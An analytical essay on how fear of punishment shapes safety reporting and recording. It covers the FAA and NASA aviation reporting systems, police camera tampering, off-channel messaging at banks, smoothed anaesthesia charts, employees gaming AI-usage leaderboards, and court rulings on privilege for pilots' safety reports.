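On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Dulles Airport, near Washington, hit a mountain in Virginia after its crew misunderstood a clearance and descended too early. All 92 people aboard died. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots and told the FAA, but there was no established way to warn other airlines.

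The FAA started its Aviation Safety Reporting Program in May 1975. It offered immunity to people who reported promptly, except for accidents, crimes, reckless operations, gross negligence and wilful misconduct. According to a popular account, nobody reported anything. General Aviation News' *Increasing safety one report at a time* (2012) says "Not one report was submitted", and *Safety through confidentiality*, from the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA), says there were still none after six months.

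Both articles draw on interviews with Linda Connell, who later ran the NASA system that replaced the programme. She retired in 2018 after 37 years at NASA, so she was probably not there in 1975. Older accounts agree that the programme failed but give no count. Eisenbraun (1980), in *The Aviation Safety Reporting System*, writes that the FAA operated it "without result", while Finlayson and Ims say people remained reluctant to report. The FAA had signed an agreement with NASA by 15 August 1975, less than four months after the programme began. It is safer to conclude that the programme attracted too few reports to be useful than that it received none.

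Fear of punishment was one reason people distrusted the FAA's new reporting programme, which asked them to confess to the agency that could take away their licences. Eisenbraun adds that many in aviation distrusted the FAA because they believed it had manipulated or left out data from its earlier near-collision study and had not shared the results. Most aviation organisations opposed the programme, and the pilots' union wanted someone outside the FAA to process the reports.

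NASA opened its Aviation Safety Reporting System on 15 April 1976. The agency had no power to punish pilots, and its researchers were already studying human error in aviation. A lawyer with flying experience checks each report and sends any that describe a crime or an accident to the Justice Department or the NTSB with the reporter's name attached. For the other reports, an analyst may phone the reporter for details. NASA then cuts off the strip with the reporter's name, returns it as proof of filing, and removes other identifying details from the report, so the FAA can learn about the hazard but not who reported it.

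According to *NASA aviation safety reporting system*, an early summary of the project, the system received 1,464 reports in its first quarter, and 1,407 of them contained information relevant to air safety. Eisenbraun gives a total of 16,000 reports in less than three years. The designers had expected about 2,000 a year but were receiving more than 5,000.

This is some of the best evidence about trust, because reporting rose sharply when the reports went to someone other than the FAA, even though the FAA's immunity had the same main exceptions under both systems. An offer of immunity may achieve little if people don't believe it, which would also explain an apathetic response in the 1960s.

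Still, other things changed along with the recipient of the reports. Before NASA's system opened, the FAA agreed to remove references to individual airlines and aircraft models from the database, then persuaded the main aviation organisations to recommend the system to their members. *Case for Confidential Incident Reporting* also credits an advisory committee drawn from across aviation, whose members promoted the system to their unions. A pilot might have reported to NASA on their union's recommendation, without having studied the immunity rules.

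### What happened when the FAA narrowed immunity

The 1976 immunity protected everyone involved in a reported incident, including people who had not filed a report. In March 1979, FAA head Langhorne Bond proposed to abolish it. NASA would still keep reports confidential, but the FAA could penalise a pilot if it learned of a violation from another source. Bond said that in 1976 and 1977 the FAA had completed 324 enforcement actions against airline pilots and the immunity had blocked another 116. He also complained that one airline had given its pilots blank forms and told them to file one whenever they might have broken a rule.

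Congressman John Burton, whose subcommittee oversaw the FAA, replied that about 28% of the blocked cases had instead failed because the FAA missed its 45-day deadline for asking NASA whether anyone had reported an incident. The president of the airline pilots' union predicted that nobody would provide detailed information if the FAA could then build a case against them. Eisenbraun points out that the FAA would still not have seen the reports. The union's mistake nevertheless supports its allies' argument that pilots might stop reporting because they misunderstood the change.

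The two sides compromised. From July 1979, only the person who filed the report could escape a penalty, and only for an inadvertent violation. The FAA could still record that the person had broken a rule. The new terms also excluded anyone the FAA had already found to have committed a violation, though this condition was later limited to the previous five years.

Reporting slowed but did not collapse. Finlayson and Ims put the total number of reports at over 32,000 by early 1983. Combined with Eisenbraun's figure for early 1979, this implies that the rate fell from about 5,500 a year to a little over 4,000. The narrower immunity may have caused some of that fall. But in 1981 the government fired about three-quarters of its air traffic controllers, who were among those filing reports, after a strike. Reporting later grew again under the narrower terms, and the system received 94,302 reports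 in 2017.

In *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*, Reynard distinguishes two kinds of protection that help explain this. Under use immunity, the regulator can't use a person's report against them. Under transactional immunity, the person also escapes a penalty if the regulator learns about the incident some other way. Reynard, who directed the NASA system, thought that such a system might succeed without transactional immunity but that use immunity was essential. The 1979 change is consistent with his view because it narrowed only transactional immunity. It doesn't test whether use immunity is essential, because the FAA never removed it.

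Transactional immunity also makes fear of punishment a reason to report. A pilot who suspects that a controller noticed a mistake may avoid a fine or suspension by reporting it to NASA within ten days. Connell's advice was "If in doubt, fill it out", and she said she would file after a possible violation just to protect herself. According to AOPA, about 42% of reports have nothing to do with breaking a rule, so self-protection can't explain all of them. Still, whether fear encourages or discourages reporting depends on whether a report protects the person who files it from a penalty or can be used against them.

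### What a count of reports measures

All these comparisons rely on counts, and a count can change for reasons unrelated to fear. In the early 1980s, the FAA cited a fall in reported near collisions as a sign that flying had remained safe after the agency lost most of its controllers. According to a 1987 Congressional Research Service report, a consumer group then obtained the original reports from three of the FAA's nine regions and found many that had never reached the national database. The FAA later raised its total for 1983 from 286 to 475 and its total for 1984 from 299 to 589. The number had been rising all along, and the apparent fall came from the FAA's handling of the reports.

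Even an accurate count would not measure danger directly. The FAA accepted any report from a pilot who believed a near collision had occurred, however far apart the aircraft were. In 1985 pilots filed 758 reports, far more than in 1984, but there were 24 mid-air collisions, the second-lowest total in 20 years.

Reports can also be misleading about where the danger is. The FAA's study of 1968 found that most of the hazardous near misses had occurred in congested airspace near large airports with air traffic control. The NTSB examined the 38 collisions of that year and found that most had happened in uncongested airspace at or near airports without air traffic control. Pilots at small airfields may have reported less often, or they may not have seen the other aircraft, in which case immunity would not have led them to report more.

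A low error count in a hospital can mean that staff are not revealing their mistakes. Edmondson (1996), in *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, compared nursing teams in eight units at two hospitals. She had expected well-led teams to make fewer medication errors, but they had higher rates of detected errors. A second researcher, who did not know the error rates, visited the units and found that staff discussed mistakes openly in some and feared blame in others. Edmondson concluded that the better teams were probably more willing to reveal errors, not more careless. The study supports a link between openness and detected errors, but because it only compared existing teams, it can't show how much reporting would rise if a hospital stopped punishing people.

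To find out why the number of reports has changed, an organisation needs a second measure of the same events that does not depend on anyone's willingness to report. An airline could use flight data to count how often its aircraft descended below their assigned altitude, then check how many of those events also appeared in a safety report. If the data showed 100 such descents in each of two years while the matching reports rose from 20 to 40, pilots would probably have become more willing to report. If the descents had also doubled, the extra reports would reflect more errors. The severity of the reported events helps to identify trivial reports.

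| Main reason for the extra reports | Events in the flight data | Share of those events that someone reported | Share of reports that are serious |
|---|---|---|---|
| More errors | Rises | Stays about the same | Stays about the same, unless the errors become more serious |
| More candour | Stays about the same | Rises | May rise or fall, depending on what people had been hiding |
| More trivial filings | Stays about the same | Stays about the same | Falls |

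Severity can also help to interpret a fall in reports. Pilots' reports of near collisions fell from 758 in 1985 to 102 in 2011. Those the FAA classed as critical, which include any in which the aircraft came within 100 feet of each other, fell from 180 to 14. Because critical reports fell slightly faster than the total, the decline can't be explained just by pilots filing fewer trivial reports. Dangerous encounters most likely became rarer, although pilots may also have been sending more of their reports to NASA.

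Data from Denmark are harder to interpret. In autumn 2002 the Danish aviation authority ran a campaign about runway incursions, in which an aircraft or vehicle enters a runway without permission. Private pilots were involved in 23 reported incursions in 2002, 52 in 2003, 31 in 2004, 18 in 2005 and 9 in 2006. The authority interpreted this as gradual improvement. Greater awareness may explain the rise in 2003, and safer behaviour the fall after it. But pilots could also have lost interest in reporting incursions as the campaign faded. Airport radar or video would help show whether incursions fell or only reports did.

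An organisation could test whether punishment suppresses candour by introducing protection from punishment at some sites before others, while keeping the reporting form, training and duty to report the same everywhere. Measuring candour without such a comparison would not show whether punishment had suppressed it. If candour rose first at the protected sites, protection would be the most likely cause. A hospital group could introduce protection one ward at a time, but a change to a country's criminal law usually has to apply to everyone at once.

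## Can people distort records that machines make?

Workers have found four ways around automatic recording, although supporters of enforcement argue that it leaves people nothing to withhold. Their reasoning is that a frightened pilot can decide not to file a safety report, but a recorder runs whether or not the pilot cooperates. Workers disable the recorder, move the conduct somewhere it can't reach, alter whatever they still enter by hand, or change how they work so that an accurate record makes them look good. Fear of punishment explains some of this, but people also avoid recording for convenience or privacy, and some distort a record to earn a reward.

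### Disabling the recorder

In the summer of 2013, a police supervisor in South Los Angeles noticed that some patrol cars were missing antennas. Officers wore transmitters that sent their voices to a recorder in the car, and each car had two antennas to extend the range. The Los Angeles Times' *LAPD officers tampered with in-car recording equipment, records show* (2014) reports that 72 of about 160 antennas in the Southeast Division were missing, along with 20 from nearby divisions. The recorders still worked without the missing antennas, but their range fell by as much as a third, so officers who walked far enough from the car could talk unrecorded.

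The department could use the recordings to discipline officers as well as to defend them against false accusations. It never established who had removed the antennas, because several shifts shared each car and the department's leaders thought an investigation would be futile. Instead, they ordered officers to document at the start and end of every shift that both antennas were in place, and the divisional commander had supervisors make unannounced checks. A police spokesman said only one antenna went missing after that.

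The tampering may have moved to other equipment. In March 2014 the department found that dozens of the transmitters worn by officers in the same division were missing or damaged, and it began investigating whether officers had lost or broken them on purpose. The antenna checks also relied on officers' own entries. The Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General examined 40 daily activity reports from that month and found no sign of the required inspection in 11 of them (*Review of Video Recordings of Arrestee Transports, Southeast Area*, 2014).

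The inspector general's staff also watched the rear-seat video from 43 journeys with arrested people and found that 13 of the 49 people in the back seats, including five officers, were not wearing seat belts. A commander had promised in 2010 that staff would regularly check the video for this, but nobody in the division had done so. The inspector general's staff also saw a sergeant use force on a handcuffed woman, which the sergeant had not reported. The cameras had recorded all of this accurately, but officers had little reason to fear being caught because nobody was watching the video.

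The Chicago Police Department found that 80% of its 850 dashcam systems were not recording sound, and blamed operator error and, in some cases, deliberate destruction (Konkol and Biasco, 2015, *80 Percent of Chicago Police Dashcams Don't Properly Record Audio*). The department reviewed the systems after the release of video of a police officer killing the teenager Laquan McDonald in 2014. None of the five police cars with dashcams at the scene had recorded sound.

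*Chicago Police Hid Mics, Destroyed Dashcams To Block Audio, Records Show* (2016) reviewed more than 1,800 maintenance logs. Over ten and a half months, technicians noted 90 cases in which a car had no microphones. In 30 more, they found evidence that officers had not switched on the sound or had "intentionally defeated" it.

The logs are good evidence that some officers sabotaged the equipment, but they don't show that sabotage caused most of the silence. John Escalante, the interim police superintendent, told the CBS reporter Audrina Bigos that technical faults disabled 12% of the cameras on any given day, and that officers also made honest mistakes. According to DNAinfo's *Hundreds of Officers Report Dashcam Problems on Daily Basis, Police Say* (2015), officers routinely had trouble getting the systems to work. Five days before the McDonald shooting, someone had requested a repair for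 one of the cars that was there. Technicians later found nothing wrong with it, but a week after that someone reported it broken again, and the department took more than four months to fix a hardware failure. The president of the police union asked how anyone could tell a mechanical fault from a human one.

In December 2015 Escalante nevertheless warned officers and supervisors that they would be disciplined if they didn't follow the dashcam rules. NBC Chicago's *22 CPD Officers Disciplined for Dash Cam Misuse* reports that within about a month, 22 people had received penalties ranging from a warning to a three-day suspension. The department also began auditing uploads every week, and said that the number of properly uploaded videos had risen by 75%.

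This supports the enforcement side, because officers evidently could have uploaded many more videos than they had been. But an upload count doesn't show how many of the videos had sound, and the department also ordered inspections before each shift, which may have caught genuine faults. The penalties were for failing to produce a record, not for anything the record showed. An employer can therefore promise not to punish honest errors found in a recording and still punish people who switch it off.

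### When officers control the switch

Many body cameras record an encounter only if the officer turns them on. Auditors can find missing footage by comparing the videos with a separate list of calls or incident reports. The Citizens Police Oversight Commission (2025, 2026), a watchdog in Philadelphia, did this for the city's 24th and 22nd police districts, respectively. The New York City Comptroller, in *NYPD's Oversight of the Body-Worn Camera Program* (2025), and the Atlanta City Auditor's Office, in *Performance Audit* (2025), made similar comparisons.

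| Police force | Incidents or calls with footage | Recordings that started late or ended early |
|---|---|---|
| Philadelphia, 24th District | 88% | 39% |
| Philadelphia, 22nd District | 28% | No comparable figure |
| New York City | 64% | 18% |
| Atlanta | 88% | About 21% |

The auditors sampled different kinds of encounter across the districts, so these percentages can't be used to rank them. The 24th District's sample contained only vehicle stops. In the 22nd, footage was most often missing when officers went to investigate premises, a category that includes domestic incidents and minor disturbances.

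Lack of skill probably doesn't explain the gaps in the 22nd District, since officers who turned on their cameras usually operated them correctly. In the 24th, according to Axios' *Philly police watchdog's body cam audit shows progress* (2025), officers ended 33 recordings early but gave the required explanation on only two. Without an explanation, nobody can tell whether an officer stopped recording for a good reason, such as a victim's privacy, or because a colleague was about to do something wrong. The Atlanta auditors likewise wrote that starting a recording late could be a mistake or an attempt to hide misconduct.

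Atlanta is the best of these cases for showing what happens after an audit, because the auditors returned. They found video for 33% of dispatched calls in their first audit, in 2018, compared with 88% in 2024. Between those years, the department also gave cameras to more units and bought models that can start automatically, so auditing doesn't explain the whole increase. According to *Audit: Bodycam Use Improving among Atlanta Police Officers* (2025), the newer cameras start when an officer nearby draws a gun or turns on emergency lights or sirens.

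At the time of the first audit, The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported that officers were most often disciplined when someone had complained about them and the footage was missing. An officer who expected no complaint therefore risked little by leaving the camera off. Supervisors were also supposed to review videos, but in 2025 more than 30% of their review forms were missing. In New York, more than half of the precincts' self-inspections were missing for the months the comptroller sampled.

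Starting cameras automatically may work better than reminding officers to turn them on. In *Hands Off*, a Princeton undergraduate thesis, Moreno (2026) compared police departments before and after they adopted a system that starts the camera when an officer draws a weapon. Departments with the system uploaded 52 to 95% more videos per encounter. They also used force 36 to 44% less often, while ordinary cameras had no significant effect. Arrest rates did not change, which suggests that force did not fall just because officers were doing less work.

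The result is promising but needs confirming. Officers draw their weapons in only a small share of encounters, so the device alone seems unlikely to explain such a large increase in videos. Departments that bought it may have tightened their rules or checks at about the same time, and those changes could also have reduced the use of force.

### Moving the conversation elsewhere

In finance, recording usually continued, but employees moved some conversations to other devices. American securities firms must keep their employees' business messages, so they archive company email and approved chat systems. From at least 2018, staff at many large firms also discussed business by text message, WhatsApp and personal email, which their employers did not archive.

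In December 2021 J.P. Morgan's securities business agreed to pay the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) $125 million for failing to keep business messages. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates derivatives, fined the bank another $75 million. On one day in September 2022, the two agencies announced penalties of about $1.8 billion against other large financial firms. The agencies didn't have to prove that any message concealed fraud, because failing to keep the messages was itself a violation.

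The penalties became smaller as the agencies moved on to other firms. In January 2025 the SEC announced another $63 million in penalties against 12 of them. Two of its commissioners, Hester Peirce and Mark Uyeda, had already urged it to rethink its approach, and Uyeda became acting chairman that month. Under new leadership the agency shifted its focus from sweeps of this kind to fraud, although firms still had to keep the messages.

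Regulators do use archived messages to punish people. Traders' chat-room messages were central evidence in the cases over the rigging of the Libor interest rate and foreign exchange markets, so by 2018 any trader had reason to be careful in a recorded chat. Staff may also have used personal devices for convenience. Clients liked WhatsApp, everyone had a phone to hand, and the pandemic sent staff home. At J.P. Morgan, even senior supervisors responsible for enforcing the rule used their personal devices, which looks more like a common habit than a plan to hide wrongdoing.

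Deleting messages is stronger evidence of concealment than using an unapproved app, because someone who just prefers WhatsApp has no need to erase anything. The derivatives regulator described a trading-desk head at Bank of America who told traders to delete messages from their personal phones. Cases like this suggest that some staff switched apps to avoid being recorded, but the size of the fines doesn't show how many, since the agencies penalised firms for unrecorded messages whatever the motive.

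Police officers can avoid recording an encounter by avoiding the encounter itself. During a trial in Rocinha, a poor neighbourhood of Rio de Janeiro, in 2015 and 2016, patrols with cameras made no video of about half the incidents they registered. They also became less likely to respond to emergency calls and to residents who asked for help in the street, which was arguably worse for people who needed the police than a missing video would have been.

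### Altering what people enter by hand

For most of the 20th century, anaesthetists copied a patient's blood pressure and pulse from their instruments onto a paper chart every few minutes. Many hospitals now use computers that store the readings directly. Researchers since Cook, McDonald and Nunziata in 1989 have compared the two kinds of record for the same operations and found that handwritten charts tend to leave out the highest and lowest values, which anaesthetists call smoothing.

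Suppose a patient's systolic blood pressure drops from 120 to 70 for three minutes and then recovers. The computer records the 70. The anaesthetist, who was busy giving a drug to raise the pressure, may fill in the chart afterwards and write 90, or record only the values before and after the drop. An investigator reading the chart would then see a stable patient.

In 2000, Benson and colleagues compared the events that staff at a German hospital noted by hand during about 16,000 operations with the events that software found in the automatic readings. Staff noted at least one adverse event in 5.7% of operations, while the software found one in 18.7%. The comparison measures missing events rather than smoothed values. Concealment probably explains only part of the gap, because software can flag an emergency when a sensor has merely been disturbed, and an anaesthetist may reasonably decide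 that a brief drop is not worth noting.

Lawyers can use an anaesthetic chart as evidence in a negligence case, so the anaesthetist has some reason to make it look tidy. But hospitals keep charts mainly to care for patients, and people may also smooth values because they rely on memory or think an odd reading is false. Either way, the chart no longer shows when the patient was in most danger. Storing readings directly from the monitor prevents this, although staff still have to enter some information, such as the drugs they give.

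Blood pressure readings also can't show what the surgical team was doing, so some hospitals have installed what their makers call black boxes, which combine video and sound from the operating theatre with the patient's readings. The best-known system came from the surgeon Teodor Grantcharov, who took the idea from aviation. It blurs faces and alters voices, and is meant to help teams learn. Even so, Simar Bajaj reported in MIT Technology Review in 2024 that some staff had turned cameras around or unplugged them, and that others had refused to work in the rooms. The recordings were not meant for discipline, so these staff were reacting to being watched or to what they feared hospitals might do later.

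### Looking good on the measure

The fourth response leaves the record complete and accurate. Small trucking operators who could no longer hide their driving hours seem to have driven faster instead, and their logs still showed the correct hours. Office workers did a simpler version of this in 2026, when some technology companies began to count how much their staff used AI.

The usual measure was tokens, the small pieces of text that an AI model reads and writes. The Decoder's *"Tokenmaxxing" spreads at Amazon as employees game internal AI leaderboards* summarises a Financial Times investigation. Amazon wanted more than 80% of its developers to use AI every week, and early in the year it began tracking token use on internal leaderboards. Employees could use a company tool, MeshClaw, to create agents that sort email or release new software. Some staff used it to automate unnecessary tasks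 just to raise their token totals.

According to Maruccia, in *Amazon employees are inflating AI usage to top leaderboards and impress managers*, Amazon's policy was that managers should not consider AI use when evaluating employees. The Financial Times' sources said that some managers tracked it anyway. One source told the newspaper that "managers are looking at it", and that some colleagues were very competitive about their totals. An employee who believed that managers were tracking AI use had a reason to run pointless tasks, even if no manager ever punished anyone for a low total.

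The account rests on three anonymous employees, too few to show how common the practice was across such a large company. But it fits The Week's *Tokenmaxxing*, which describes a leaderboard set up by an employee at Meta. The leaderboard gave heavy AI users digital badges and titles such as "Cache Wizard", and its top user averaged 281 billion tokens. Status was an obvious motive there, so no threat was needed.

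Employers soon lost interest in high totals because they were paying for the tokens. *A flex in corporate America, AI 'tokenmaxxing' fades* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press report, describes companies whose AI costs had risen without a similar rise in productivity. Meta took down its leaderboard. *Tokenminimizing* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon scrapped its own. Other companies capped what staff could use. A cap removes the reason to waste tokens, but it doesn't make token use a better measure of useful work. An employee who expects managers to reward thrift may avoid using AI even where it would help.

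People who change their behaviour to look good sometimes do behave better. *Improving police behavior through artificial intelligence* (2026) describes randomised trials in two large American police agencies, in which AI software reviewed body-camera footage that nobody would otherwise have had time to watch. Officers in one agency had fewer interactions that fell below professional standards, and officers in the other had more that were highly professional. The software assessed something close to what the public wants from the police, whereas an Amazon employee could double their token count without doing any useful work.

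### Which records resisted distortion

The records hardest to distort were those that a machine started and filled in by itself. Anaesthetists did not have to copy out readings that a computer stored directly, and truckers could no longer write down fewer hours than they had driven. An aircraft's flight data recorder also works this way. People can still change the values in such records, but they have to interfere with the equipment, which is harder to pass off as forgetfulness than pressing a button late.

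Recording also works better when people can't easily do the same thing unrecorded. Recording conversations is much harder to enforce than recording flights, because a trader can continue a conversation on another phone, but a pilot can't fly the same passengers on an unrecorded aircraft. A firm can ban unapproved apps, but it can't easily check the ban without searching its employees' personal phones.

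Someone also has to be able to tell when a record is missing. Dispatchers and officers recorded calls separately from the camera footage, so police auditors could calculate how often cameras stayed off. No similar list exists of the conversations traders should have had on the firm's systems. Where a list does exist, the officers or managers who check it also need checking, as the missing inspection forms in Los Angeles, New York and Atlanta show.

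Employers therefore have a reasonable response to people who disable recorders. They can remove the switch, compare the recordings with another list and punish unexplained gaps. These measures would not have helped Amazon. A machine counted the tokens, employees could not edit the count, and every token was real, but managers still could not tell from the totals who was doing useful work.

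## Do promises not to punish hold?

Amazon had a policy against judging staff by how much they used AI, but some employees thought their managers were checking the totals anyway. Pilots and nurses also have to guess whether safety records will be used against them. A promise to use records only for learning can fail because the organisation breaks it, or because someone who never made the promise, such as a court or a prosecutor, obtains the records.

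### When the employer holds the data

*Pilots*, a Seattle Times article by Gates, describes a dispute at Horizon Air, a regional airline owned by the same group as Alaska Airlines. In July 2019 the pilots' union wrote to the group's board about an unspecified "safety-critical event" the previous summer. The union alleged that Horizon's managers had "maliciously and improperly used" protected flight data against the pilots involved, and that the whole monitoring team had then resigned, including the company's representatives. It also said that the vice president of flight operations, John Hornibrook, had overridden the gatekeepers, and that managers had identified crews when describing incidents in training classes.

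The group's spokeswoman, Bobbie Egan, denied this. She said the company "had no insight into who the crew was" in the 2018 event and had never punished a pilot because of flight data.

The two accounts contradict each other on whether managers knew who the pilots were. They conflict less about the harm, because the union complained partly that managers had admonished and embarrassed pilots, which a company can do without formally punishing anyone. The resignations are the union's best evidence, since the company's representatives had no obvious reason to quit over a false complaint, and Egan's quoted replies don't mention the resignations. But the union repeated its allegations to members just after the press had published a memo in which Hornibrook criticised pilots' attitude to safety, so the union had a reason to turn attention back to management.

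The dispute was still open when Gates wrote. Union representatives had met Horizon's chief executive in October and planned a second meeting, but the airline then replaced him. The union told its members that they might be "starting again at square one".

A pilot in this position depends mainly on the agreement between the airline and the union, because the FAA's 2001 rule restrains only the FAA. The union can file a grievance or withdraw its cooperation, but withdrawing could also end the learning. An Alaska Airlines captain gave Gates an example of the learning that could be lost. In 2002 the airline told its 737 pilots not to extend the spoilers (wing panels that slow the aircraft) above 270 knots. Flight data for the following month showed 45 breaches, most of them lasting seconds. The airline showed pilots the figures without naming anyone, and the next month there was one breach. This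 is one anonymous captain's account, but such a large fall is unlikely to be chance.

Regulators can break their promises too, especially if they made them only as policy. AVweb's *FOQA*, a lawyer's article from the late 1990s, describes an FAA enforcement handbook under which the agency could use crash-recorder data only to support other evidence. The FAA nevertheless used such data to try to suspend pilots' licences, according to published decisions in the pilots' cases. The 2001 rule for monitoring data is firmer because it is a binding regulation. The article also points out that a ban on using flight data in enforcement could stop an innocent pilot from using it as a defence.

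### What the public can obtain

In 2012, Congress barred the FAA from releasing voluntarily submitted safety reports and flight monitoring data under the Freedom of Information Act (49 U.S.C. § 44735, *Limitation on disclosure of safety information*). The bar also applies to other federal agencies that receive the information from the FAA, but it does not cover de-identified information.

The older regulations in 14 CFR Part 193 let the FAA designate certain kinds of voluntarily submitted information as protected. The FAA's *Designation of Flight Operational Quality Assurance Information as Protected from Public Disclosure* (2022) does this for flight data and updates an order from 2003. Before the original order, airlines with approved programmes had not let even summary data leave their premises. They also feared that someone at the FAA might release the data improperly despite the order,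 and the agency expected to win their trust only in stages. Reports to the Danish authority fell by half after its files became public in 1997, which suggests that such fears can matter.

The order still lets the FAA publish de-identified summaries to explain a change in its rules or to warn people about a problem they need to correct. It also allows the agency to release data to support enforcement against criminal or deliberate acts.

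These laws restrict government agencies but not the airline, which has its own copy of a pilot's report. A journalist may be unable to get the report from the FAA, but someone suing the airline can ask a judge to make the airline hand it over.

### What civil courts have ordered

Before an American civil trial, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, a process called discovery. A party can refuse if it has a privilege, a legal right to withhold evidence. Courts have disagreed about whether airlines have such a privilege for pilots' safety reports.

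In December 1995 an American Airlines flight crashed near Cali, Colombia, killing 159 people. Lawyers for the victims wanted documents from the airline's new reporting programme, the first ASAP, and the airline withheld 23 of them. It first claimed a "self-critical analysis" privilege, which some courts recognise for a company's internal reviews. The federal judge's order, *In Re Air Crash Near Cali, Colombia on December 20, 1995* (Marcus, 1997), rejected that argument because the airline had shared its pilots' reports with the FAA and the union.

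Marcus then considered creating a new privilege. He used four factors that the Supreme Court had applied to conversations between psychotherapists and patients:

- whether disclosure would make people less candid
- whether the privilege would serve the public interest
- how much useful evidence courts would gain by refusing the privilege
- whether the states had recognised something similar.

No state had recognised the privilege, but Marcus found that the other factors favoured the airline. On the third factor, he reasoned that refusing the privilege might gain the courts very little evidence, because if pilots stopped writing reports, later plaintiffs would have none to demand. The plaintiffs suggested sealing the reports and removing pilots' names, but Marcus thought pilots would still write less candidly if they knew their airline's opponents could use the reports in court.

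The privilege Marcus created was qualified. The plaintiffs could overcome it by showing that the information was important to their case and that they couldn't get it elsewhere. He would then read the documents privately and weigh the plaintiffs' need against the damage to confidentiality. Reports from before the crash might show, for example, that American already knew about navigation hazards around Cali.

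Eleven years later, another federal judge reached the opposite result. Forester (2008) held in *In re Air Crash at Lexington, Kentucky, August 27, 2006* that Comair's ASAP reports were not privileged. Comair's pilots had tried to take off from a runway that was too short, and the crash killed 49 of the 50 people aboard. The law firm Holland & Knight summarizes his reasoning in *Court Holds Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP) Materials Not Protected by Privilege* (2008). Comair admitted that Congress had not created a privilege for these reports, but asked him to infer one from the law that limits what the FAA can tell the public. Forester decided that giving the reports to the plaintiffs under a confidentiality order did not release them to the public. He set the Cali ruling aside because the FAA had since issued Part 193, which expressly allows disclosure when a court orders it.

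Marcus asked whether a privilege would do more good than harm, while Forester looked for one that Congress or the FAA had already created. They also disagreed about whether confidentiality orders work. Marcus thought pilots would withhold information even under such an order, whereas Forester was unconvinced by predictions that disclosure would ruin the programme. According to Claims Journal (2008), Forester compared Comair's argument to "cymbals banging together very loudly". The president of ALPA, the pilots' union, warned that the ruling could destroy ASAP nationwide, and Southwest told the court that staff would be much less likely to report problems if they might be drawn into lawsuits.

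AIN (2008) reported that Comair handed over the reports in March 2008. The programme survived nationally, although it lapsed at Comair and two other airlines later that year because of disputes about discipline by employers. The most pessimistic prediction was therefore wrong, but the programme's survival doesn't show whether pilots began to leave things out of their reports.

Canadian law creates a privilege for on-board recordings only. In March 2015 an Air Canada flight struck the ground while landing in snow at Halifax, and 25 people went to hospital. Passengers sued the airline, the manufacturer Airbus and others. Airbus wanted the cockpit voice recording for its defence. The airline, its pilots and the Transportation Safety Board, which held the only copy, opposed releasing it.

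The Supreme Court of Canada's *Canada (Transportation Safety Board) v. Carroll-Byrne* (2022) explains that a cockpit recording stays confidential unless the party seeking it shows that the public interest in the proper administration of justice outweighs the privilege. A judge considers whether the recording is relevant, how much it would prove and whether it is necessary to the case. The judge should also look for other ways to fill gaps in the evidence, such as using the Board's report to refresh the pilots' memories. The judge weighs the need for the recording against the pilots' privacy and the risk to safety if crews talk less freely in the cockpit.

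The judge who first heard the request listened to the recording in private and concluded that it was needed to fill gaps in the pilots' evidence about the cause of the accident. Seven of the nine judges of the Supreme Court of Canada upheld his order to disclose the recording, according to the court's summary. The two dissenters largely agreed with the majority about the test for disclosure but thought he had applied it wrongly, partly by counting the aims of class actions in favour of disclosure.

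An American court took a similar view of a cockpit recording in a case described by Holland & Knight (2010). The court said such a recording is often "the only piece of neutral evidence in an air crash case", and released the audio under a protective order limiting who could hear it. Pilots can't be sure that even a privileged recording will stay private, because a judge decides after the accident how much the case needs it.

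### Why prosecutors are rarely bound

Airlines cannot stop a state from prosecuting their pilots, and aviation regulators seldom can, because other officials usually bring criminal cases. A legislature can bind prosecutors, as Denmark's did in 2001 for cases based on a person's own report, but it has to accept that some serious wrongdoing might go unpunished. American law contains no such promise for voluntarily submitted safety data, since Part 193 lets the FAA disclose protected information for a criminal investigation.

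European rules mostly call for states to balance justice against the continued supply of safety information. National criminal law can override the limits that Regulation 376/2014 puts on legal proceedings, but Article 15 requires aviation and judicial authorities to agree on that balance in advance.

Regulation 996/2010, which covers accident investigations, generally allows cockpit recordings and statements given to investigators to be used only for safety purposes. But a court or another competent national authority can release them if it decides that the benefits outweigh the harm to the current investigation and future ones. States may limit the cases in which this can happen. A pilot who speaks to an investigator therefore has some protection, but a prosecutor may still see the statement.

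After the Lexington ruling, the Flight Safety Foundation complained that prosecutors in several European cases had tried to use information volunteered to accident investigators. The 2010 regulation later made such use harder, but it can't remove the fear of a trial itself, which may have silenced the Dutch controllers.

### What secrecy can hide

People injured in a crash often need records that only the airline holds. Rapoport and Teich (2011) argue in *The Erosion of Secrecy in Air Disaster Litigation* that lawsuits uncover safety problems that public investigations miss, because the NTSB does not decide who was at fault. Both represented a victim's family in the Lexington case, so they have a professional interest in open records, but they cite documents and sworn testimony.

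Comair marked more than 190,000 pages as confidential, along with every transcript from more than 130 sworn witness interviews. Forester rejected almost all of these claims and in the end protected 109 exhibits and about 22 pages of testimony.

In one report that became public, from January 2003, a captain described how his crew had taken off from runway 31 at Corpus Christi, Texas, after the tower cleared them for runway 35. Later that year the FAA recommended that pilots check their heading instrument before take-off to confirm they were on the right runway. Three years later, the Lexington crew took off from the wrong runway. A Comair captain who chaired a union safety committee testified that he had recommended adding the heading check and that the airline had not done so. He also described a "rash" of similar errors on the ground.

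Nobody can be sure that the check would have prevented the crash. But the episode weakens the case for using records only for learning, because that case assumes an airline will act on what it learns. Outsiders did not know that Comair had been warned until a judge opened the files. But the Corpus Christi document was an irregularity report to the company, and Rapoport and Teich do not describe it as an ASAP report, so it is better evidence for opening ordinary company records than for opening reports that pilots filed under a promise of confidentiality.

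Some secrecy has little to do with candour. In 1987 the FAA and the aviation industry published guidance telling pilots to stay at least 3 nautical miles from thunderstorms near airports. USAir's manual omitted this distance when one of its aircraft crashed in a storm at Charlotte in 1994, killing 37 people. In the lawsuits that followed, the government produced the thunderstorm rules of eight other airlines, but under a protective order. American Airlines' manual also omitted the distance when one of its aircraft crashed after landing in a storm at Little Rock in 1999, killing 11 people.

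Rapoport tried to use the eight airlines' rules in the Little Rock case. The lawyers there eventually received them, but again under a protective order, so the public never learned how many airlines had left the distance out. The rules contained no one's admission of a mistake, so publishing them would not have discouraged pilots from reporting their own.

The FAA's order on flight data also protects from public disclosure the specific corrections that an airline reports to the agency. The FAA can check whether the airline changed its training and whether the change worked, but passengers have to take both on trust.

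### Protecting the analysis and opening the facts

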